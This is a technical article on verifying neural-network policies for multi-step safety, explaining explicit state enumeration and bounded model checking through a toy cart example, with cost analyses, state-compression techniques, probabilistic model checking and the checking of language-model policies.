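# Explicit State Enumeration and Bounded-Length Verification as Baselines for Checking Neural-Network Policies

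## The safety question and a small example

A neural-network policy is a function, computed by a trained neural network, that picks one action in every state of a system. For example, it might choose whether an aircraft climbs or descends when another gets close, or which move a block-stacking robot makes next. Engineers mostly obtain such policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A policy with a high average reward can still cause a rare disaster, so researchers in one branch of formal verification try to prove that a trained policy can never bring the system from an allowed start state into an unsafe one. Formal verification means proving things about a program, whereas testing only samples its behaviour.

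Most tools that verify neural networks check only single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which checks one decision over a range of inputs, from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and its environment over time. Only three entries in its table of tools are multi-step. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) had noted the same focus on single calls of the network. Two methods address the multi-step question directly. Explicit enumeration runs the policy through every state it can reach, one by one. Bounded-length verification, also called bounded model checking (BMC), gives a solver a formula that has a solution exactly when the policy can reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of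 steps.

### The system

The definitions needed here come from two papers, both titled *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) dealt with systems in which every action has one outcome, and Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) allowed actions to have several.

A system has a finite list of state variables, each an integer with a lower and an upper bound. A state gives every variable a value, so the number of states is finite, though it may be very large. The policy chooses among action labels, and operators define what each label does. An operator consists of a label, a guard (a constraint on the current state) and an update (new values for some variables, written as linear expressions in the old ones). Each state that satisfies the guard has a transition, under that label, to the state that the update produces.

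Several operators can share one label. If their guards hold in different states, the label's effect depends on the state. For example, in the sliding-tile puzzle that Vinzent and colleagues use, the policy chooses only among left, right, up and down, and separate operators move the individual tiles. If two guards hold in the same state, the label has two possible outcomes there and the system is non-deterministic.

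Non-determinism in this sense carries no probabilities, so a proof of safety must cover every outcome, however unlikely. For this reason, Vinzent and colleagues left the usual slippery road out of Racetrack, a driving game on a grid, because a car can always crash if every action may fail. More recently, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) takes the likelihood of outcomes into account for one family of methods.

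A toy system is enough to show all of this at work. Picture a cart on a short track. Its position x runs from 0 to 10, and a counter c, from 0 to 99, records failed moves. There are two labels, right and left, and each of them can succeed or fail:

| Label | Outcome | Guard | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | success | x ≤ 9 | x := x + 1 |
| right | failure | x ≤ 9 and c ≤ 98 | c := c + 1 |
| left | success | x ≥ 1 | x := x − 1 |
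| left | failure | x ≥ 1 and c ≤ 98 | c := c + 1 |

Once c reaches 99, the counter is full and moves can no longer fail. The system has 11 × 100 = 1,100 states. The counter is irrelevant to safety because it never affects where the cart can go, but it multiplies the number of states by a hundred. The 2022 benchmarks have a more natural version of this counter, a cost variable that increases when a move of a block or tile fails.

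### The policy and the question

The network has one input for each state variable, one or more hidden layers, and one output for each action label. Each hidden neuron adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0. The policy selects the action label with the highest output.

The cart's network has two hidden neurons and ignores c:

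- h1 = ReLU(x − 4)
- h2 = ReLU(x − 7)
- output for left = h1 − 3·h2
- output for right = 1.5

Working through the positions gives the whole policy.

| x | h1 | h2 | left | right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | right |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | right |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | left |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | left |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | right |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | right |
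| 10 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 | right |

At x = 10 the policy picks a label that no operator can carry out. The definition permits this, and the run stops. A policy that gets stuck in a harmless state therefore counts as safe, even if it is useless, and finding such dead ends requires a separate check. Many practitioners avoid the problem by letting the policy choose only among applicable actions. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) later built this filter into their method in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*.

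Fixing the policy removes many transitions from the system. The policy π chooses the label π(s) in state s, so the policy-restricted state space keeps a transition from s to s′ under label a only if π(s) = a. Non-deterministic outcomes remain, because the policy chooses the label but does not control whether the move succeeds.

The safety question needs two constraints. The start condition describes the allowed start states, here the three states with x ≤ 2 and c = 0. The unsafety condition describes the states the system must never enter, here those with x = 10. The policy is unsafe if some path in the policy-restricted state space leads from a state that satisfies the start condition to one that satisfies the unsafety condition. Otherwise it is safe.

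The table shows that the policy is safe when the cart starts at 0, 1 or 2. From these positions, the policy pushes right until x = 6, where it chooses left. That move either returns the cart to 5 or, if it fails, leaves it at 6. The cart therefore never reaches 7, so it cannot reach 10. If the cart started at 8 or 9, however, the network would drive it to the end of the track.

### What a verdict is worth

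A method that finds the policy unsafe should be able to show a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions and outcomes leading from an allowed start state to an unsafe state. Anyone can replay this sequence to check whether it is correct. A verdict of "safe" comes with no such sequence, so confidence in it depends on the method.

A method is sound if the policy is safe whenever the method reports that it is. It is complete if, with enough time and memory, it settles every case correctly, without false alarms or "don't know" answers. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) made completeness a main goal in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* and accepted heavier computation to get it. Both properties depend on the question being asked. A check that covers L decisions (L is the horizon) can be sound and complete for "can the policy reach an unsafe state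 within L steps?" without determining whether the policy can reach one at step L + 1.

Many methods give up completeness and work on an over-approximation, a simplified model that includes every behaviour of the real system and may add others. If the model has no path to an unsafe state, neither does the real system. An unsafe path in the model that has no counterpart in the real system is called a spurious counterexample. The crudest over-approximation of the cart under its policy drops the policy and lets the cart move right or left from any position. In that model, eight successful moves to the right take the cart from x = 2 to x = 10. This path is spurious because the real policy turns the cart back at x = 6.

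If states are made of bounded integers, there are finitely many of them, so enumeration must end and a complete method exists, even where it would take too much time or memory to run. Real-valued states remove this guarantee. Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it must eventually reach a given set of states. Their proof encodes the tape of a Turing machine in two real numbers, and it works even if every action has a single outcome. Questions with a fixed horizon remain decidable. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, found the same divide for a larger class of systems and properties, and based their procedures for the undecidable cases on bounded checks.

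### Why one decision is already hard

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and either returns values that make it true or reports that there are none. A network can be encoded in such a formula one neuron at a time. The formula for checking whether the cart's policy ever chooses right at a position from 6 to 9 combines 6 ≤ x ≤ 9, the definitions of h1 and h2, and the condition 1.5 > h1 − 3·h2.

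The trouble comes from the ReLUs. Each of them is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, with output 0. Once the solver has fixed one of the two for every neuron, only linear constraints remain, and those are easy. Two neurons give four cases:

- Both inactive: this needs x ≤ 4, which contradicts x ≥ 6.
- Only h2 active: this needs x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 7 together, which is impossible.
- Only h1 active: the output for left is x − 4, so right wins only below x = 5.5, again too low.
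- Both active: the output for left is (x − 4) − 3(x − 7) = 17 − 2x, so right wins above x = 7.75, and x = 8 is a solution.

With n ReLUs there can be 2^n cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed in *Reluplex* that a plain encoding runs into this blow-up in practice, which limits it to very small networks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the blow-up to the part of the solver that handles "or", which may try every combination and run a linear-arithmetic procedure afresh for each. The solver that Katz and colleagues built delays splitting by letting a ReLU constraint stay violated for a while and trying to repair it by adjusting values. It splits into two cases only occasionally. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which the plain encoding could produce 2^300 cases.

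The problem is still hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution can be checked quickly but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the problem remains hard even under tight restrictions on a network's structure and weights, and in networks made only of ReLUs.

The solution x = 8 also shows that a step-wise check can raise a false alarm. The network does choose badly at 8, but the cart never gets there. Such a check can also miss a real failure because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state when small errors add up over a long run.

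### Why sequences of decisions are harder

A policy's choice determines the state in which it must choose next. Vinzent and Hoffmann name two sources of difficulty besides the network itself. The first is the number of start states, which can be huge even when a short formula describes them. One transport task in the 2022 experiments has more than 11.7 million. The second is the number of states that the policy can reach from a single start when actions have several possible outcomes. Both are forms of state explosion, in which the number of states multiplies with every variable added. In the words of the 2022 paper, verifying a policy "compounds" this explosion with the difficulty of analysing even one decision.

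For a solver, the compounding takes a different form. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) describes how to check n steps by writing n copies of the network and the environment into one set of constraints, a construction known as unrolling. It also shows that checking one step and checking n steps are both NP-complete, but that classification does not reflect the size of the problem. Ten decisions of the toy network contain 20 ReLUs and so up to 2^20 combinations, about a million, and each move can also succeed or fail. The largest networks in the 2022 experiments have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 128 ReLUs per decision.

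The families of methods differ in which of these difficulties they accept. Explicit enumeration never splits a ReLU, since it only evaluates the network on concrete numbers, but it has to visit every reachable state. (Marzari and colleagues use "enumeration" in their survey for something else, computing the set of inputs on which a network errs.) Bounded-length verification lists no states but needs another copy of the network for every further step; k-induction, an extension of it, tries to turn a bounded check into a proof for all time. Policy predicate abstraction groups states by true-or-false constraints and searches the resulting over-approximation. For continuous states, other methods carry whole sets forward step by step. Anyone who proposes a new method of these kinds has to show that its added complexity is useful, but has little to compare it with. In 2022 Vinzent and colleagues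 found neither an established competitor nor an established set of benchmarks, and four years later Marzari and colleagues still report no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. Enumeration and bounded-length verification can serve as baselines because they need no abstraction and no hand-picked predicates. If enumeration finishes a task in a second, an abstraction gains nothing on that task, and if a bounded check finds a crash three steps from the start, the policy is unsafe and no proof of safety exists. On tasks small enough for enumeration to finish, comparing its verdict with the new tool's also exposes mistakes in the tool.

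## Enumerating every state the policy can reach

Explicit enumeration is an ordinary graph search through the policy-restricted state space. It keeps a set of the states reached so far and a queue of those whose successors it still has to compute.

```
for each state s that satisfies the start condition:
    add s to seen and to the queue
    if s is unsafe: return UNSAFE with the path [s]

while the queue is not empty:
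    s = the oldest state in the queue (remove it)
    a = the label with the highest network output at s
    for each operator o with label a whose guard holds in s:
        t = the state that o's update produces from s
        if t is in seen: skip t
        add t to seen and to the queue; parent[t] = s
        if t is unsafe: return UNSAFE with the path back from t
return SAFE
```

The inner loop runs through every operator whose guard holds, so it covers all outcomes of the chosen label.

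For the cart, the queue starts with positions 0, 1 and 2, all with c = 0. At x = 0 the network outputs "right". The successful move leads to x = 1, which is already in the seen set, and the failed move gives a new state with x = 0 and c = 1. The search eventually reaches positions 0 to 6 with every counter value from 0 to 99, or 7 × 100 = 700 states. It evaluates the network once per state and computes 1,393 successors, of which 696 are duplicates. The queue is then empty and no state had x = 10, so the verdict is "safe".

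This verdict holds for runs of any length. When the queue is empty, the seen set contains all start states and every successor of every state in it, so no run can leave the set. A separately written program can confirm this in one pass over the saved set, without relying on the search. If the search finds an unsafe state, the stored parents give the path to it. Taking the oldest state first makes the search breadth-first, so that path is as short as possible.

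### Generating the start states

The first line of the pseudocode requires the individual states that satisfy the start condition, which is given as a formula. Trying every assignment works for the cart's 1,100 states but is infeasible for large systems. A solver can instead find the states one at a time, with a constraint added to exclude each one found, but the formula then grows with every start state.

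The enumeration baseline that Vinzent and colleagues built in 2022 uses Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, in a binary search over the variables' domains. This worked best of the several methods they tried. On the cart, such a search would check whether a start state exists with x between 0 and 5, and whether one exists with x between 6 and 10. No start state exists in the second range, so the search discards it and keeps splitting the first until every variable has a single value.

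The baseline then runs the policy from each start state in turn, keeping one shared record of visited states. From x = 0 the cart can reach all 700 states, so the other two start states add no new ones. Three separate searches would visit 700 + 600 + 500 = 1,800 states. Because the baseline searches from one start state at a time, the first counterexample it finds may not be the shortest.

The other 2022 benchmarks have far fewer start states than the transport task: 202 for stacking six blocks, 1,000 for Racetrack, 4,139 for stacking eight blocks, and 4,900 for the sliding-tile puzzle.

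### What drives the cost

Let R be the number of reachable states and b the average number of outcomes per state. Apart from generating the start states, the cost is roughly

- time ≈ R × (one network evaluation + b × one successor computation)
- memory ≈ R × the size of one state

The horizon does not appear in either line. The cart's farthest reachable state is 103 steps from the start (four successful moves and 99 failures), and the search processes it once, like any other state. Loops add no extra work either, because the search discards any state it has already visited.

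Network size affects enumeration only by changing the computation needed for each evaluation, which grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with ten inputs, four outputs and two hidden layers, one evaluation takes 480 multiplications with 16 neurons per hidden layer and 4,992 with 64, about ten times as many. For a solver that may have to split every ReLU, the same change raises the number of possible cases from 2^32 to 2^128.

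Extra variables are a different matter. Suppose the cart has m counters instead of one, each running from 0 to 99, and a failed move may raise any one of them. The reachable states then number 7 · 100^m:

| Counters m | Reachable states | Memory at one byte per variable | Steps to the farthest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1.4 KB | 103 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 210 KB | 202 |
| 3 | 7 million | 28 MB | 301 |
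| 4 | 700 million | 3.5 GB | 400 |
| 5 | 70 billion | 420 GB | 499 |

A real program needs more memory than this because hash tables keep some slots free and the stored parents also take up space. The safety question itself does not get harder from row to row.

Real models show the same growth. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) models small networks whose neurons communicate by pulses. Going from one neuron to a chain of four raised the number of reachable states from 18 to 362,289.

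The total number of states is easy to compute from the variables' ranges, but it is a poor estimate of R. *BehaVerify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking behaviour trees (tree-shaped controllers common in robotics), reports both numbers for a family of test models. In a plain encoding, the tree of depth 6 has about 2^123 states, of which only around 20,000 are reachable.

A larger start set increases R only if it contains states the policy would not otherwise reach. For example, letting the cart start with any counter value raises the number of start states from three to 300, but the number of reachable states stays at 700. If every action has one outcome, each start state contributes a single path, so R is at most the number of start states times the length of the longest path.

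### Unsafe policies can be cheap to expose

These resource requirements apply to a full proof, but a search that finds a violation can stop early, sometimes very early. For example, raising the constant output for right in the cart's network from 1.5 to 3.5 makes the policy always go right, because the output for left never exceeds 3. The policy will then drive the cart to the end of the track.

With four counters, this policy can reach 11 · 100^4 = 1.1 billion states. However, the shortest path to a violation takes eight successful moves from x = 2, and only 2,277 states lie within eight steps of the start set. Breadth-first search therefore finds the violation after storing at most 2,277 states.

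Depth-first search, which always expands the newest state, can be even faster because every run of this policy ends at x = 10. But if it starts at x = 2 and tries failures first, it fills all four counters before the cart moves and returns a path of 404 steps, which is a valid counterexample but tedious to read. Breadth-first search loses its advantage when the violation is deep and the system branches a lot, because it must first store every state closer to the start.

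### Ways to stretch the limits

The simplest speed-up is to evaluate the network on many states at once. This suits breadth-first search because the queue usually holds thousands of states, and the search can compute their labels in one matrix multiplication. At a million states per second, the 700 million states of the four-counter cart take about 12 minutes. A batch may run slightly past the first unsafe state, which is harmless. Batched floating-point results can also differ in the last digits from those of single calls.

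Faster evaluation soon makes memory the bottleneck. Laarman, van de Pol and Weber (2011), in *Parallel Recursive State Compression for Free*, report that their search on 16 processor cores filled 64 GB in seconds. One step changes only a few variables, so most of a new state duplicates parts already in memory. They therefore store each pair of neighbouring values once, in a table, then store pairs of references to those pairs, and so on up a tree until one reference stands for the whole state. In the best case a new state adds a single pair of references, which takes 8 bytes. Across 279 experiments the median compression was within 17% of the optimum for this method, with practically no loss of speed.

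Tree compression loses no information, so the verdict is as trustworthy as before. How much memory it saves depends on the model. The four-counter cart needs only five bytes per state uncompressed, so 8 bytes would take more memory, but a system with a hundred variables would save a lot. The order of the variables also matters, because the tree can share a repeated stretch of values only if that stretch lines up with one of its branches (*Recursive Variable-Length State Compression for Multi-Core Software Model Checking*, 2020).

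Zheng, Price and Myers (2020), in *Using Decision Diagrams to Compactly Represent the State Space*, instead store the visited states in a decision diagram, a graph that merges identical parts of many states. This would suit the cart well because its reachable set consists of all combinations of seven positions and 100 values per counter, so the finished diagram needs only one node per variable. But the search still visits the states one at a time, so it still needs the 700 million network evaluations.

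Hashed storage saves more memory in general, at the risk of a wrong verdict. Dillinger and Manolios, in *Bloom Filters in Probabilistic Verification*, analyse a scheme that never stores the visited states themselves. A Bloom filter is an array of B bits, all 0 at first, with k hash functions that each map a state to a position in the array. To record a state, the search sets its k bits to 1. To test whether a state is new, it looks at the same k bits. If one of them is 0, the state is certainly new. If all are 1, the search treats the state as seen, although other states may have set those bits. After i states, the chance of such a mistake on a new state is

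(1 − (1 − 1/B)^(ik))^k

Each mistake makes the search miss a reachable state, along with any states reachable only through it. Dillinger and Manolios call the first kind of loss a hash omission and the second a transitive omission. As a rough rule, they put total omissions at about twice the number of hash omissions, but the ratio depends heavily on how well connected the system is.

Applying their formula to the four-counter cart shows the trade-off between memory and missed states. With 10 bits per state and seven hash functions, the filter takes 875 MB, a quarter of the memory for exact storage, but the search wrongly discards about 940,000 states. With 32 bits and 24 functions, it discards about nine, but the filter takes 2.8 GB, only a fifth less than the original 3.5 GB. The saving is much larger for states of 100 bytes, where the same 2.8 GB would replace 70 GB. A counterexample found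 this way is still genuine, because the search followed that path. A verdict of "safe", however, covers only the states that the search kept. Repeating the run with different hash functions helps, since each run is likely to drop different states.

Symmetry reduces the number of states. The cart's four counters are interchangeable, so the search can sort their values before it stores a state and treat (3, 0, 7, 1) and (0, 1, 3, 7) as the same. This leaves 30.9 million of the 700 million states. The method is exact only if the network gives the same output when the counters' values are swapped. The cart's network does, because its output doesn't depend on the counters. A trained network with a separate input for each counter generally gives them different weights, which makes the method unsound.

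A better approach is to build the symmetry into the model before training. The 2022 transport task does this by using variables that record how many packages are at each of ten places, not where each package is. Fifteen identical packages, spread over the truck and the nine places on the near side of the bridge, allow 1,307,504 arrangements. With nine positions for the truck, that gives 11,767,536 start states, which matches the figure of "more than 11.7 million". If the model tracked every package separately, there would be 9 × 10^15 start states. By the same count, the whole task has at most 32.7 million states. At one byte for each of the 12 variables, they would take up about 390 MB, a tenth of the 4 GB at which the 2022 baseline ran out of memory. A program that stored states more compactly might well have finished this task.

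Removing irrelevant variables can help even more. Without its counters, the cart has seven reachable states. A variable is safe to drop if the unsafety condition does not mention it, it does not affect the variables that matter, and the network does not read it. The cart's counter slightly violates the second condition, because a full counter prevents further failures. Dropping it lets the cart fail any number of times, but this only adds behaviour, so a proof of safety for the reduced model also holds for the original.

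The network is usually the obstacle here too. The sliding-tile puzzle has only 9! = 362,880 arrangements, but each of its eight tiles also has a cost variable. Even if each variable had only ten values, the costs would multiply the count by up to 100 million. Vinzent and colleagues trained some policies that take these costs into account and others that do not. An enumerator could drop the cost variables for policies that ignore them, though their description of the baseline mentions no such step. It could not drop them for policies that use them, at least not exactly. *BehaVerify* used a leaner encoding to shrink the total state space for trees of depth 7 from 2^226 to 2^10.

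### When outcomes have probabilities

Enumeration also works when the model assigns probabilities to outcomes. Such a model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action available in a state has a probability distribution over next states. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. The question then becomes how likely the policy is to reach an unsafe state, rather than whether it can.

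The search builds the chain as in the pseudocode, but it also records probabilities and does not stop at the first unsafe state. A probabilistic model checker then computes p(s), the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It sets p(s) = 1 for unsafe states and p(s) = 0 for states from which no path leads to one. For every other state, p(s) is the average of p over its successors, weighted by their probabilities, which gives a system of linear equations. The probability from the start states is 0 for the original cart, however often moves fail, and 1 for the variant that always goes right. A probability of exactly 0 means the same as the verdict "safe" in the version without probabilities.

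Storm is a model checker commonly used for the second stage. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical introduction to it. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to neural policies. It queries the network in each state it reaches and expands only the chosen action, so it doesn't build the rest of the MDP.

The savings depend on how much the policy controls. In a taxi task, the MDP has 8,576 states and the trained policy reaches 252. In a collision-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, the policy reaches exactly a million of about 1.08 million states. The agent and two obstacles have six coordinates, each with ten possible values, so all 10^6 combinations of positions are reachable. The policy still cuts the transitions from 118.6 million to 29.3 million, enough for Storm to handle the induced Markov chain on a laptop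 with 8 GB of memory, where it ran out of memory on the full model.

Building that chain took 3,106 seconds, or about 320 states per second, and checking it took 226 seconds. On a 12 × 12 grid, the tool still built the chain, with almost 3 million states, but the check failed. At about 320 states per second, the four-counter cart would take 25 days instead of the 12 minutes estimated above for batched evaluation.

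Many trained policies are random. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities. COOL-MC at first handled such policies by always taking the most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, follow every action with nonzero probability. They multiply the probability of choosing an action by the probability of its outcome and add up the products that lead to the same next state. If the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to state B with probability 0.2, this adds 0.06 to the probability of the transition to B.

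They compared three ways of building the model. The table gives the number of states and the total time for each.

| Task | Most probable action only | Every action the policy may take | Full MDP, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a busy road) | 123; 2.5 s | 496; 11 s | 496; 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber (climbing past falling objects) | 8,192; 146 s | 40,960; 1,313 s | 40,960; 0.4 s |
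| Avoidance (dodging two obstacles) | 625; 1.5 s | 15,625; 1,325 s | 15,625; 2.0 s |

The random policies reached every state of the full model, so restricting the search to states the policy can reach did not reduce the number of states. Following only the most probable action in each state is much faster, but it checks a different policy. In Crazy Climber, this gave a collision probability of 0, while the real policy collides with probability 1.

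Storm built the 40,960 states of Crazy Climber in 0.4 seconds without the policy and 1,313 seconds with it, so the policy accounted for nearly all of the build time. But a larger network did not always mean more time per state. Building took about 0.03 seconds per state for Crazy Climber, whose network has 1,024 neurons per layer, and about 0.08 seconds for Avoidance, whose network has 64. States in Avoidance have many more successors, 57 on average compared with fewer than seven in Crazy Climber.

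### Any policy that can be run

Since the search uses only the policy's output in each state, it works for any architecture, including those that no solver can encode. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies the Markov-chain check to policies that run on quantum circuits, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to policies for treating intensive-care patients.

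The policy can also be a large language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turn each state into a text prompt, ask the model for an action and parse its reply. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The verdict therefore applies only to that model, prompt wording, seed and parser, and changing any of them requires a new check.

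They tested five small open models, which ran on the same machine as the checker. One of the tasks was Frozen Lake, a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of the models fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it cannot have reached the goal either, because it reached only four states and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares. These scores are weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

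Llama 3.2 needed 678 seconds for 691 states in a stock-trading task, about a second per state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and reached the five-hour limit on the trading task. The trained network's chain took less than a second to build on either task. At one second per state, even the cart with two counters would take 19 hours. Network size matters little when each evaluation takes microseconds, but a language model can be large enough to make enumeration impractical.

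The policy must also be memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. An agent that remembers its earlier conversation qualifies only if the model includes that memory in the state, which multiplies the number of states again. In related work, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) builds a Markov chain from the text that a language model may generate, with no external system to control.

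In another variation, the language model writes the policy and the search then checks it. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models write all the weights of small networks, without any training, for tasks with up to 16,496 states. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability of success.

Gross's results also show that grading a policy's decisions one by one can be misleading. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both of their jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result. Gross also added a safety rule that the taxi must never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. With this rule, correcting one network against a list of optimal actions raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 98.4% but lowered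 the probability that it satisfied the requirement from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker repaired the network. *BehaVerify* describes a similar case, in which a drone's network was 99.95% accurate but the drone never reached its target because the network kept repeating an action that made no progress.

A proof by enumeration covers only the model states that the search explored. When Gross took the six taxi networks written for two jobs and checked them on three jobs, four still succeeded with certainty. The other two never finished the third job because they went wrong in states after the second job, where the two-job model had already ended.

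## Asking a solver about all paths up to a fixed length

Bounded-length verification describes an unknown path of L steps in one formula, with a separate set of variables for each state on the path. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds give a run from a start state to an unsafe one. Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu introduced the idea in 1999 as bounded model checking, to find errors in finite-state designs such as circuits without building the decision diagrams that earlier tools relied on.

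### Writing the formula

For the cart and L = 1, the formula uses x0 and c0 for the state before the move and x1 and c1 for the state after it.

```
bounds    0 ≤ x0 ≤ 10,  0 ≤ c0 ≤ 99,  0 ≤ x1 ≤ 10,  0 ≤ c1 ≤ 99
start     x0 ≤ 2,  c0 = 0
network   z1 = x0 − 4,   h1 = if z1 ≥ 0 then z1 else 0
          z2 = x0 − 7,   h2 = if z2 ≥ 0 then z2 else 0
          left = h1 − 3·h2,   right = 1.5
step      (right > left,  x0 ≤ 9,            x1 = x0 + 1,  c1 = c0)
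       or (right > left,  x0 ≤ 9,  c0 ≤ 98,  x1 = x0,      c1 = c0 + 1)
       or (left > right,  x0 ≥ 1,            x1 = x0 − 1,  c1 = c0)
       or (left > right,  x0 ≥ 1,  c0 ≤ 98,  x1 = x0,      c1 = c0 + 1)
unsafe    x1 = 10
```

All five parts of the formula must hold at once. Here they cannot, because x1 is at most x0 + 1 and therefore at most 3. The solver returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable). For L = 2, the formula also includes new variables x2 and c2, a second copy of the network that takes x1 as input, and a second step part. The unsafety condition then applies to x2 instead of x1.

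The encoding follows the one Vinzent and colleagues give for a single decision. A hidden neuron takes two lines, a linear sum and an if-then-else for the ReLU, while an output neuron needs only the sum. The state variables are integers, and the network's internal values are real numbers. Every copy of a state variable needs its bounds, or the solver could use an out-of-range counter value such as 250. Equations such as c1 = c0 are also necessary, because without them the solver could give c1 any value within its bounds.

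Using strict inequalities to pick the winning action can make the solver miss real paths when outputs tie. Suppose the cart's constant output for right is 3 instead of 1.5. Right then wins everywhere except at x = 7, where both outputs equal 3. A program that breaks ties in favour of right drives the cart from x = 2 to the end of the track in eight steps. But in the formula, neither right > left nor left > right holds at x = 7, so no step leads out of that state and the solver returns UNSAT for every L. Writing ≥ instead of > restores the missing path, but it allows both labels at a tie and so raises a false alarm if the real program prefers left. An exact encoding has to include the program's own tie-breaking rule. If ties go to the label that comes first in the list, the winner's output must be strictly greater than those of earlier labels and at least as great as those of later ones. *Exact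 and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) assumes a fixed rule of this kind. Vinzent and colleagues use strict inequalities throughout. Exact ties should be rare with trained weights, but a proof still has to cover them.

### Raising the horizon

Users rarely know in advance how long a dangerous path would be, so the usual procedure starts small.

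```
for L = 0, 1, 2, ..., Lmax:
    add the variables and bounds for state L
    if L > 0: add a network copy and the step from state L−1 to state L
    solve everything so far together with "state L is unsafe"
    if SAT:      return UNSAFE with the path that the values describe
    if TIMEOUT:  return "no unsafe state within L−1 steps"
    if UNSAT:    drop "state L is unsafe", add "state L is safe"
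return "no unsafe state within Lmax steps"
```

A SAT result means the policy is unsafe, provided that the formula matches the real system. The counterexample is as short as possible because the loop has already excluded all shorter paths. For the cart that always goes right, the loop returns UNSAT for L = 0 to 7, then finds a path of eight successful moves from x = 2 at L = 8.

An UNSAT result is a proof only about paths of exactly L steps. Together with the earlier rounds, it covers all paths of up to L steps, but not longer ones. A timeout gives no information about paths of L steps, though the results for smaller horizons still hold.

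Skipping the small horizons to save time can make an unsafe policy look safe. The cart that always goes right stops at x = 10, where no operator applies. Its longest run has ten successful moves and 99 failures, or 109 steps in total. A single query for L = 110 therefore returns UNSAT, even though the policy can crash after eight steps. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) instead requires that at least one of the k states on the path be bad. This also covers shorter paths, but only if they can be extended to k states, so it would also miss the crash here. Adding a do-nothing step to states where a run stops solves the problem in both versions.

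### What the horizon costs

The cart's farthest reachable state is 103 steps from the start, so UNSAT for every L up to 103 would prove the cart safe. The next section covers the separate argument needed to show that 103 is enough. At L = 103 the formula contains 208 integer variables, 103 copies of the network and 412 operator alternatives. Its 206 ReLUs allow 2^206 combinations of active and inactive, or about 10^62. Some of these are impossible because the second neuron can be active only if the first one is, which leaves three cases per copy and 3^103 combinations, or about 10^49. Enumeration answers the same question with 700 evaluations of the network.

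Eliyahu and colleagues explain that, in general, checking t decisions of a network with n neurons is like checking one network with t·n neurons, so the worst case grows from 2^n to 2^(t·n). For a policy with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, twelve decisions involve 384 ReLUs. With 64 neurons per layer, three decisions reach that number.

Large start sets, on the other hand, add little work. The formula contains the start condition rather than a list of start states, so it has the same length for three start states as for the 11.7 million in the 2022 transport task. Irrelevant variables also add little work. The cart with four counters has 700 million reachable states, but its formula gains only three variables and six operators per step, and no ReLUs.

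The start set does have an indirect effect, through the bounds. Since x0 ≤ 2, the position after t steps is at most 2 + t. The first neuron can be active only when x ≥ 5 and the second only when x ≥ 8, so the first must be inactive in the first three copies of the network and the second in the first six. A solver that computes these bounds has nine fewer ReLUs to split, and none to split up to L = 3. If the cart could start anywhere from 0 to 4, the bounds would show only five ReLUs to be inactive.

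### Choosing a solver

General SMT solvers such as Z3 accept the formula almost as written above. They handle integers, "or" and if-then-else directly and calculate with exact fractions. Their weakness is the network, because they treat the if-then-else for a ReLU like any other case distinction.

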